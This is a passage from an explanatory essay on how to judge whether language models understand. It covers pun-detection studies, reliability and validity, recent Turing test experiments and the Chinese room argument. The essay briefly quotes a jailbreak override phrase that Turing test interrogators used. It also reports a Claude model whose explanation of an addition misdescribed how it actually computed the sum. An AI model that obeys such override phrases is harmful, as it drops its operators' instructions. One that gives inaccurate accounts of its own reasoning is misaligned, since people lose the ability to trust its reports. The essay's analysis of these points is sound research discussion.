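# How to Assess Whether a Language Model Understands, and How Far One Conversation Can Be Trusted

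## What is being judged when someone asks whether a language model understands?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people who use one form a view on whether it understands what they type. They mostly base that view on conversation alone, and important decisions sometimes depend on it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and receives an intriguing diagnosis. Before she acts on it, she needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected, or is only parroting medical language.

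The same problem arises on a smaller scale when someone types "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" into a chatbot and asks why it is funny. The chatbot replies that "dragon" sounds like "drag on", that long stories drag on, and that fairy tales have dragons in them. The answer is good, and the user concludes that the chatbot understands the joke.

To get from the reply to the conclusion, the user has to assume several things, probably without noticing:

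- that the model would answer much the same way if someone asked again;
- that it worked the answer out from the sentence, and did not reproduce an explanation from its training data (puns circulate online in many versions);
- that the question, which announced that there was something funny to find, did none of the work;
- that a system able to explain a pun can also do the other things that go with getting it, such as noticing when a pun fails;
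- that "understands" has one meaning here, and that a good explanation is evidence of it.

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, tested whether models notice when a pun fails. They took 200 puns and spoiled each one in four ways. In the fairy-tale sentence, they replaced "dragon" with "wyvern" (close in meaning, wrong sound), "prolong" (close in meaning to the hidden "drag on"), "brag gone" (similar sound, no sense) or "tick" (a random word). They asked seven models whether each sentence contained a pun. GPT-4o, the best of the seven, correctly said no to only 33% of the sound-alikes and 59% of the sentences like the one with "prolong". The models rejected more than 80% of randomly generated sentences, so they had no general habit of saying yes. Native English speakers reviewed 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found that in 50 of them the model had paired two words that do not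 sound enough alike to make a pun.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are already old. Zangari and Marcuzzo also suspect that the models fail partly because they tend to go along with whatever the prompt seems to suggest, which is a different problem from not getting jokes. Still, a user who had seen only the good explanation would not have guessed that the models had these failings.

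### How a model produces a reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token in position $t$, and each factor is the probability of that token given everything before it. To write a reply, the software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and picks again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred picks.

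Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the question about the dragon the model gives a probability of 0.8 to tokens that begin a correct explanation and 0.2 to tokens that begin a wrong one. Of the users who ask the same model this question in the same words, four in five will see it get the joke and the rest will see it miss. Each chosen token also becomes part of the input for the next, so a bad early choice can make the rest of the reply wrong too.

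The context is all the text the model is given when it produces its next reply. The user sees only some of it. The company running the chatbot usually puts its own instructions before the first message, such as what tone to use or which topics to avoid, and the software may add search results or documents. The messages so far, from both sides, come after that. The context has a maximum length, which Schüle puts at 512 tokens for early models and several hundred thousand for those of 2024. Text outside the context can affect the reply only if training on it changed the model.

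A session is one conversation from start to end, and a new session normally begins with nothing from the last one. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that turn a text into probabilities, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. Within a session, the software sends the model the earlier messages again with each new one, but it does not carry them into the next session. Some chatbots have a memory feature that saves notes or passages from old sessions and adds them to the context of new ones, so a conversation that looks new to the user does not start empty.

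A run is one repetition of the same prompt to the same model in a fresh session, so ten runs give ten separate samples. Ten questions in a single session don't count as ten runs, because each reply depends on the ones before it.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model's training task reveals little about how the model performs it. A model may predict the next token by a crude trick or by a much better method, so describing it as a predictor does not settle whether it understands, though some readers will feel that it does. One small network, trained on a large table of sums, seemed at first only to memorise them. After further training, it could also do sums it had never seen, because a compact general procedure had replaced the memorised answers.

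### Four things that "understand" can mean

Specialists disagree about the question too. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could, in some meaningful sense, understand language. The researchers split roughly evenly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The book also cites Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion that the question may have no single answer, because there may be different kinds of understanding. People arguing about chatbots use the word "understand" in at least four senses and shift between them.

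Understanding often means using a concept correctly across cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never come across. In this sense, a system understands what a pun is if it can sort new sentences, including hard ones, into puns and non-puns, and a single correct answer covers only one of these many cases.

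People also use "understanding" to mean being able to explain. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats an explanation as an attempt to pass one's mental model of a thing to somebody else. On that account, being able to explain something is a good sign that a person understands it, and a way to spread that understanding, but it is not the understanding itself. The philosopher Henk de Regt has taken the opposite view, that understanding a phenomenon is the same as having an explanation of it.

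The dispute makes little practical difference with human beings. Someone who can explain a procedure can usually also carry it out and spot mistakes in it, so a teacher who hears a good explanation can fairly safely assume the rest. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this assumption is much riskier with language models, and they report two cases in which it failed. In one, an experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it used "soft" to end a line that had to rhyme with "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no.

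In the other case, a Claude model added 36 and 59. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. Researchers who traced the computation inside the model found that it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. The explanation described a valid way to add but was wrong about what the model had done.

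In a more demanding sense, understanding involves grasping how facts depend on one another. Someone can learn from a report that a house burned down because of faulty wiring and still have almost no idea how wiring starts a fire. Many philosophers hold that understanding takes more than accepting that one fact explains another. Stephen Grimm, whose view is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares understanding to having a map of dependences, which lets a person anticipate how a change in one part will or won't alter the others. Alison Hills holds that understanding requires "cognitive control", the ability to work with the connection between facts and draw new inferences from it.

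The doctor needs this kind of understanding from her model. Understanding the fairy-tale pun requires a modest version of it. If the tales were short, the joke would fail because short tales do not drag on. If the animal were a wyvern, it would fail because "wyvern" does not sound like "drag on". A system that understands the pun in this sense should be able to say whether the joke would still work, and why, after changes it has never been shown.

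Finally, the question may be about the conscious experience of understanding, or what it is like to grasp something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* retells an example by Galen Strawson in which Jack, who knows no French, and Jacques, who is French, both hear "La vie est belle" but experience it differently. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference goes beyond how the sentence sounds, since a familiar language also sounds different from an unfamiliar one.

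Testing whether a language model can sort cases, explain, or trace dependences does not show whether it has any experience of this sort. Philosophers illustrate this with an imagined "zombie", which talks and acts exactly like a conscious person but has no experience at all, and so would pass every such test. Even in people, the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to the ability. De Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they do not.

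### Reliability, validity and the two ways of being wrong

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well the measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, and the research on puns provides an example.

Zangari and Marcuzzo found six stock patterns, such as "Old … never die, they just …", in a widely used collection of English puns. In the part of the collection set aside for testing, 173 sentences contained one of the patterns, and 171 of those were puns. A program that answered "pun" whenever it found a stock pattern would get 171 of those 173 sentences right every time. Its score would be perfectly reliable but worthless as a measure of whether the program gets jokes. Zangari and Marcuzzo also built a new set with as many non-puns as puns for each pattern. When GPT-4o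 called a sentence in this set a pun, it was right about 80% of the time, some 18 points lower than on the old collection.

The judge can also be unreliable. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) had eight models explain 600 jokes of four types and found that none could reliably explain all four. One of the three researchers graded all 4,800 explanations, and two students regraded a sample of 320. When the grades were reduced to pass or fail, the students agreed with the researcher only 80.5% of the time, though they had read the same explanations. The chatbot user with the dragon joke is a single grader whose judgment nobody checks.

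Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired has performed badly but still knows the language. An observer sees only performance and has to infer competence from it, and can overestimate or underestimate that competence.

False credit means concluding that a model has an ability it lacks. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early model, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The model did so reliably, but it used actors' names as cues, because certain names went with good reviews in the training data and others with bad ones. Replacing a name with one that had the opposite association often reversed the model's classification.

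False denial is the reverse error of concluding that a model lacks an ability it has. Rai and colleagues studied models that made mistakes in balancing brackets. They found that some of the models' internal mechanisms handled brackets reliably, but unreliable ones outweighed them. Amplifying the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from roughly zero to nearly 100%, revealing an ability that no one could have detected from the wrong answers alone.

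The user who was impressed by the dragon joke may be crediting the chatbot with understanding it lacks. Another user, who tries one pun, gets nonsense back and decides that the chatbot only parrots text, has no better evidence and may be missing understanding that is there. Whether any amount of conversation could rule out both errors is a philosophical question. How often they happen depends partly on how much changes from one session to the next.

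### What a single session holds fixed

A model's reply is one sample from the many it could have produced, and nothing in it shows whether the others would have been similar. Asking again in the same conversation does not help much, because the first answer is now in the context and will influence the second. The user needs a fresh run to get an independent sample.

The user also sees the model's answer to only one wording of a question. A model may do well when asked "Why is this funny?", which presupposes that the sentence is funny, but badly when asked "Does this sentence contain a pun?" In Zangari and Marcuzzo's tests on newly collected puns, GPT-4o scored between 78 and 87 out of 100, depending on how the prompt presented the task.

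The user also sees the model in only one setting, and most of that setting is hidden from them. It includes the company's instructions, any notes from a memory feature, the earlier messages, the tools the chatbot can use, and how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. A bookshop's chatbot told to be playful and a bank's chatbot told to stick to account questions may run on the same model. When a customer asks about the dragon, the bookshop's chatbot explains it, while the bank's politely offers help with a statement instead.

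## Do language models pass the Turing test?

The user who asked about the dragon joke had no human reply to compare with the chatbot's. Tests derived from a 1950 proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing can provide that comparison. In an imitation test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine, a human or both, and the machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a human by its replies. Some language models have passed such tests against ordinary members of the public, mostly in conversations of five to fifteen minutes and with detailed instructions on how to come across as a person. Researchers disagree about how much evidence a pass requires.

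### Turing's game and his prediction

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to avoid an argument about what the word "think" means. He described a parlour game and asked whether a machine could do well at it. The game begins without a machine:

1. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y.
2. The interrogator types questions to both and has to work out which is the man and which the woman. They type their answers, so that their voices give nothing away.
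3. The man tries to mislead. If the interrogator asks about his hair, he may claim that the longest strands are nine inches long.
4. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.
5. A machine then takes over the man's part.

Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" with the machine as with the man. Most later versions replace the game between a man and a woman with one in which a machine and a person both claim to be the human.

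Turing imagined the interrogator asking for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The witness (Turing's term for the player who answers) declines to write the sonnet, then spends about thirty seconds adding 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621, which is wrong by 100. An instant, correct answer would have made the interrogator suspect a machine. Turing accepted that a machine might lose the game because it thinks in a way very unlike a person, so losing would not show that it cannot think.

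Turing also made a prediction, which people often mistake for the criterion. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. A machine could fulfil that prediction by fooling interrogators in 30% of games. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists several rival ways of scoring the test, including one that treats the prediction as the pass mark. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges at a contest, and some people counted this as a pass. Turing did not specify how long the game should last or how many times to play it. In 1952 he thought no machine would pass for at least a hundred years.

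Turing's criterion has no fixed percentage because it depends on how often men fool interrogators in the original game. If men succeeded 35% of the time, the machine would have to as well. Experimenters today usually skip the man-woman game and test whether interrogators do better than guessing, which makes the standard 50%. This is harder for the machine than Turing's criterion, unless men fool interrogators at least half the time.

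### Why a third player makes the test harder

Many experiments use a simpler, two-party version in which the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human. Turing described something similar in 1952, with a jury questioning a single hidden player. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that he worried jurors might answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. A juror who always answered "human" would also spoil the result, because every machine would pass.

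With two witnesses, one of them certainly human, neither habit is possible, because the interrogator has to choose which one is human. The interrogator can also compare the machine's replies with a real person's instead of relying on a general idea of how people type. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives both reasons for thinking the three-party form more demanding. It adds that a 50% score in a three-party test means interrogators pick out the human no better than chance, whereas a machine judged human half the time in a two-party test may still be judged human less often than real people are.

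By the end of the twentieth century, programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, had come nowhere near fulfilling Turing's prediction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later experiments with the two-party test. In 2023 Jannai and colleagues had more than 1.5 million players chat for two minutes with a person or a language model, and players facing a model recognised it only 60% of the time. In 2024 Jones and Bergen found that judges took GPT-4, with its best prompt, for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for actual humans. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports another two-party test, in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, again less often than they did real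 people. When other researchers ran three-party games with older language models, interrogators spotted the machine more than 90% of the time.

### The Jones and Bergen experiments

Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran two sets of five-minute games and reported them in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The players in the first set were 126 psychology undergraduates at one university, with an average age of 21. Those in the second were 158 people with an average age of 39, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. The journal version, published in May 2026, added a set of longer games.

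Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, with a person in one and a machine in the other, and sent the first message in both. No message could exceed 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that they did not arrive suspiciously fast. At the end, the interrogator chose which one they thought was human, said how confident they were and gave a reason. Participants did not find out after each round whether they had been right. There were 1,023 usable games, and the median game had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

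Jones and Bergen tested three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. They also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. People have long credited ELIZA with a mind because its replies read like a person's, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a control, because if interrogators could not tell even ELIZA from a human, they were presumably not trying, or the game gave them too little information.

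All the language models received a basic prompt explaining that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included the rules, some recent news and facts that the human players would know. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, which is an instruction to adopt a particular human character and style, in this case those of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

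The table shows each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 games |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% of 108 games | 65% of 139 games |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% of 53 games | 47% of 70 games |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% of 65 games | 42% of 76 games |
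| ELIZA | 18% of 60 games | 27% of 73 games |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% of 54 games | 25% of 71 games |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. LLaMa won 56% with the persona and 38% without it, and ELIZA won 23%.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, nearly three times as often as they picked the actual human. Guessing would not have produced such a lopsided result, so in a sense they could tell the two apart, but they drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how a person or an AI chats, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

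Many of the interrogators who chose ELIZA did so because it did not behave like the AI systems they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Gullibility may also explain some of ELIZA's 23%.

The undergraduates were better than the Prolific participants at identifying the human, whichever machine they faced. They were talking to fellow students and could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus, which may have helped. However, they also did better with nearly every kind of question, and they still judged GPT-4.5 with its persona, rather than another student, to be the human more than two-thirds of the time.

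#### What the persona prompt changed

Jones and Bergen chose the persona by testing five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and keeping what worked best. They then ran the main experiments with new games, so lucky results in the exploratory study could not inflate the published win rates. But those win rates are for a prompt that had already beaten four others, and someone who writes a prompt without this testing should expect lower win rates.

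They argue that the need for a persona does not undermine the pass. Every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and a model without any would fail for a trivial reason, such as saying that it is an AI. This seems right if the question is whether a language model can imitate a person, but it is much less reassuring if the question is whether the model understands. The persona prompt is a hidden instruction, like those that made the bookshop's chatbot playful and kept the bank's to accounts. It doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's parameters, and an instruction to use slang presumably did not double what the model understood about the world.

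The low scores also suggest that the win rate is a poor measure of understanding. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. By that measure, a large language model from 2025 would understand about as much as a rule-following program from the 1960s.

#### What interrogators asked

Turing expected questions about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen sorted their games by the kinds of questions asked, placing some games in several categories, and found that interrogators mostly made small talk. Interrogators asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

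Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions (for example "ignore all previous instructions"). Few tried either. Jones and Bergen do not know whether these tricks exposed the machines or whether the people who thought of them were better interrogators. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Those about human experiences may have helped little because models train on a vast amount of text in which people describe things like being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

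When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were more accurate when they mentioned how directly a witness dealt with questions, or that a witness did not know something an AI would know. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy.

#### Fifteen minutes instead of five

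Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games that interrogators could not end early. The 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

The fall from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% may not be due to the extra ten minutes, because the model changed as well. LLaMa is a better comparison because it was tested in both studies. Its win rate with Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%, which could be due to chance given the number of games. Interrogators in the five-minute study were more accurate against LLaMa when the game lasted longer, but exchanging more messages made no difference in the fifteen-minute study. An interrogation of several hours might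 go differently, but no one has yet shown that it would.

### Passing by finding no difference

By the usual definition, a machine passes a three-party test if interrogators do not pick the human significantly more often than they would by guessing. "Significantly" means by a margin that guessing would produce less than 5% of the time. A small experiment is more likely to miss a real difference from guessing, so the fewer games researchers run, the easier it is for the machine to pass.

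GPT-4.5 without its persona, for example, won 32 of 76 games (42%) against Prolific participants. Interrogators who were only guessing would produce a result that low about 9% of the time, so the score was not significantly below chance. With the same win rate over 147 games, the number GPT-4.5 played with its persona, that probability would have been about 3%. The score would then have been significantly below chance, and the model would have failed.

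It helps to look at the whole range of win rates that fit the data. For a machine that wins a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ games, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 42% of 76 games, this runs from about 31% to 53%. The data fit a machine that interrogators cannot tell from a human, and they also fit one that interrogators catch more than two times in three. (The formula treats the games as independent. They were not quite, since the same interrogator played several.)

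Jones and Bergen knew about the problem and had two answers to it. The first was that interrogators did catch ELIZA, which shows that they were paying some attention. But ELIZA is an easy target, and people who can spot it might still miss a smaller difference. The second answer is better. GPT-4.5 with its persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups, with an interval of roughly 67% to 78% across all games. That is a positive finding, and more games would have strengthened it.

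Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, rely on the weaker kind of pass. They ran a Turing test in Finnish in May 2026 and expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models have far less Finnish than English to learn from and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from formal written Finnish. Earlier research had also found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis struggled to pass as majority Finns.

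The test had no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. The judge sent each question to a person and to the model, saw both answers at once, and guessed which came from the person. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Segersven and Henttonen reduced the researcher's part in writing the persona by giving the model the game description that the human players received and having it write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one clue that judges might have used.

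They scored the verdicts with an identification ratio. It is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong and 0 if right and wrong verdicts balance. Judges who said they were uncertain count as undecided. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided:

$$\text{identification ratio} = \frac{17-16}{17+16+3} = \frac{1}{36} \approx 0.03$$

This was not significantly different from zero, so by the rule that Segersven and Henttonen had fixed in advance, the model passed. But 36 games leave a lot of room. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual scores spread, was 0.97. Dividing it by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of about 0.16, and the 95% interval is

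$$0.03 \pm 2.03 \times 0.16 \approx -0.30 \text{ to } 0.36$$

If no judge were undecided, a ratio of 0.36 would mean that judges were right 68% of the time, and a ratio of −0.30 that they were right 35% of the time. The Finnish result is therefore consistent with a win rate for the model of anywhere from about 32% to 65%. That range includes GPT-4.5's 36% win rate without its persona. The experiment gives no sign that Finnish judges could spot the model, but it is far too small to show that they could not. It also included no weak machine, such as ELIZA, to test how well these judges could detect machines.

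To show that a model is indistinguishable from a person, an experiment should first state how far from 50% the model's win rate can be and still count as indistinguishable. Suppose the limits are 40% and 60%. With 100 games, the interval around a win rate of exactly 50% only just fits between them, and a win rate of 52% would push the interval past 60%. With 400 games, the interval extends about five points either side, so it would still fit if the win rate were a few points away from 50%.

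The judges' individual guesses are more informative than the final average. When judges relied on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, they were wrong more often than right (a ratio of −0.35). The ratio was 0.14 when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, though the latter could be chance because there were only 24 such guesses. Half the judges started with language. Many of them took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, much as American interrogators may have done with the persona's slang. The average was therefore near zero partly because some judges followed a misleading clue, and it does not show that they had no useful ones. These figures are rough because the two researchers often disagreed at first about which strategy a judge had used.

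### Imitating one particular person

A model trying to pass as human can imitate any person. Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game instead requires it to pass as a specific person to people who know that person.

The interrogator chats with two players, X and Y, in a shared room for up to ten minutes. One is the target, who behaves naturally, and the other is an impersonator. The players have to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't identify the target simply by asking what the target gave them for their birthday. In a first study with ten groups of three people, the researchers found that interrogators pay attention to writing style, personality and facts about the target's life. They then built a system around a language model to impersonate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's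 private messages.

Friends and colleagues of this researcher acted as interrogators. In 20 rounds, the system played against the real researcher, and interrogators picked the researcher in 13. In another 10 rounds, the system and a friend both pretended to be the researcher, and interrogators picked the system in 7.

Neither result differs significantly from chance. Under the rule used in Finland, the system would have passed as the researcher, since the interrogators who chose between them did no better than guessing. Wellyanto and colleagues do not claim that it passed. They call the results suggestive and note that so few rounds could reveal only a large difference. Their caution is justified, because a machine that won 7 of 20 rounds against the real person could have a true win rate from about 15% to 59%.

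Other evidence also suggests that individuals are harder to imitate than people in general. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a related project, the Individual Turing Test, in which models' imitations of a volunteer were much less convincing to the volunteer's acquaintances than to strangers. They also cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues of "digital twins", models supplied with a person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers to new questions correlated only weakly with the person's own (0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

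### What a pass measures

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and they do not claim that GPT-4.5's win rate measures its intelligence. In 1950 a machine's lack of intelligence would have revealed it, so humanlikeness and intelligence seemed much the same. Now that computers do sums and play chess better than people, an interrogator may take a witness's ignorance as a sign that it is human. People's ideas of machines also keep changing, so a prompt that fooled interrogators in 2025 may stop working.

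They also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. Substitutability has practical consequences whether or not the machine understands anything. A company might replace staff who handle short chats, and a fraudster might run hundreds of fake friendships at once. Segersven and Henttonen propose, more narrowly, that a pass shows a machine can display credible membership of a particular social group. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

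Jones and Bergen argue against the idea that the models won by tricks alone. They say a model might lose because of something superficial, but to win it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This argument is weakened by how often interrogators relied on superficial things. If they choose between two witnesses by spelling and slang, a model can win by getting those right without being better at anything else. The doctor with the puzzling case would learn very little from such a game, because chatting about someone's morning doesn't require understanding how a disease causes its symptoms. A separate, philosophical question is whether a machine would have to understand if nobody could ever tell it from a human.

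Still, the format has an advantage over most tests of language models, because an interrogator can invent a question on the spot and follow up on anything odd in the answer. Those tests usually consist of fixed lists of questions, and the questions or their answers may have been in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A model may also use a shortcut, like the stock phrases that gave away so many puns in the English collection. An interrogator who suspected that a witness had only memorised the dragon joke could change the dragon to a wyvern and ask whether the joke was still funny.

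Few of the interrogators in these experiments took that approach, and the games gave them little reason to. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, rewarding correct answers, and letting people practise with feedback before they judge. Nobody yet knows whether interrogators prepared this way could reliably identify a model that fools everyone else.

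## Could any conversation prove or disprove understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine would have to understand what it said if no interrogator, however well prepared, could ever tell it from a person. Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the disagreement to two pictures of intelligence. Some people think intelligence is like a cold. A boy can fake a cold to get out of school, because he can cough and stay in bed without having the germ. Others think it is like fluency in Italian. If a man has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian, it is silly to suggest that he is only faking fluency.

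Part of understanding seems to be like fluency, since someone who always uses a concept correctly across many cases has the ability. The felt experience of understanding is more like the germ. The arguments below are mostly about what lies in between.

### Turing and the minds of other people

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

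1. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts. To be certain that someone thinks, one would have to be that person.
2. People credit one another with thinking anyway, on the evidence of what others say and do.
3. It is inconsistent to accept this evidence from people and refuse it from a machine.
4. So a machine that converses as well as a person deserves the same credit.

Turing wrote that people usually follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He thought most people, Jefferson included, would rather extend this convention to machines than doubt every mind except their own.

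Turing also pointed out that examiners already use conversation this way in oral exams, where they question a student to find out whether he understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The machine says that "a spring day" wouldn't scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. A chatbot user who swaps the dragon for a wyvern is testing the model in the same way.

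However, people have more evidence than behaviour when they credit others with minds. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, says it is natural to think that dogs and apes have mental states because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and because they have eyes, noses and skin, so they are evidently made of much the same stuff as we are. Other people resemble us even more closely, while a chatbot lacks this physical similarity. The same conversation is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person, though it is still some evidence.

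### Searle's Chinese room

Searle knows no Chinese. He imagines that he is locked in a room while people outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes. The rules tell him which characters to pass back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain background information, a story and questions about it, and he is returning the answers. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The story doesn't say, but any reader can tell. With good enough rules, Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He concludes:

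1. In the room, he does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. So running the right program and giving the right answers is not enough for understanding.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whether neurons or transistors play that role. He regarded human beings as machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

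The best-known objection, the systems reply, grants that the man understands no Chinese but holds that the whole system does, which includes him, the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the characters meant "hamburger". Searle adds that if symbols going in and out were enough for understanding, we might have to say that a stomach understands, because it too processes information at some level of description.

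Searle's answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. Defenders of the systems reply can deny this and say that a man who had memorised such a rulebook would be running a second mind whose knowledge he could not reach. That sounds absurd, but so does memorising the rulebook, and intuitions about a man with a ledger may be a poor guide to someone who could do it. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that it passes the Turing test, and whether passing is enough is the point in dispute. This is fair, but the main reason for rejecting the second mind is that it seems incredible, which doesn't settle the question either. Shieber calls Searle's underlying assumption "too woolly to argue against".

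The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot that can see hamburgers and pick them up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to a thing because of a causal connection between them. Searle answers that the man in the room could do the computer's job here too. Some of the characters he received would come from a camera, and some of those he sent out would move an arm, but he would not know this. Searle also says the reply concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. Anyone who accepts the robot reply should therefore doubt that typed conversation alone could prove understanding, because it does not show whether the machine has the right connections to the world.

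### Block's machine and the size of the universe

Turing mentioned one device that he thought nobody would mistake for a thinker, a recording of someone reading a sonnet. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a recording that could hold up its end of any conversation. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions all make sense. To keep that party consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

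1. The interrogator types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The interrogator types another sentence.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on.

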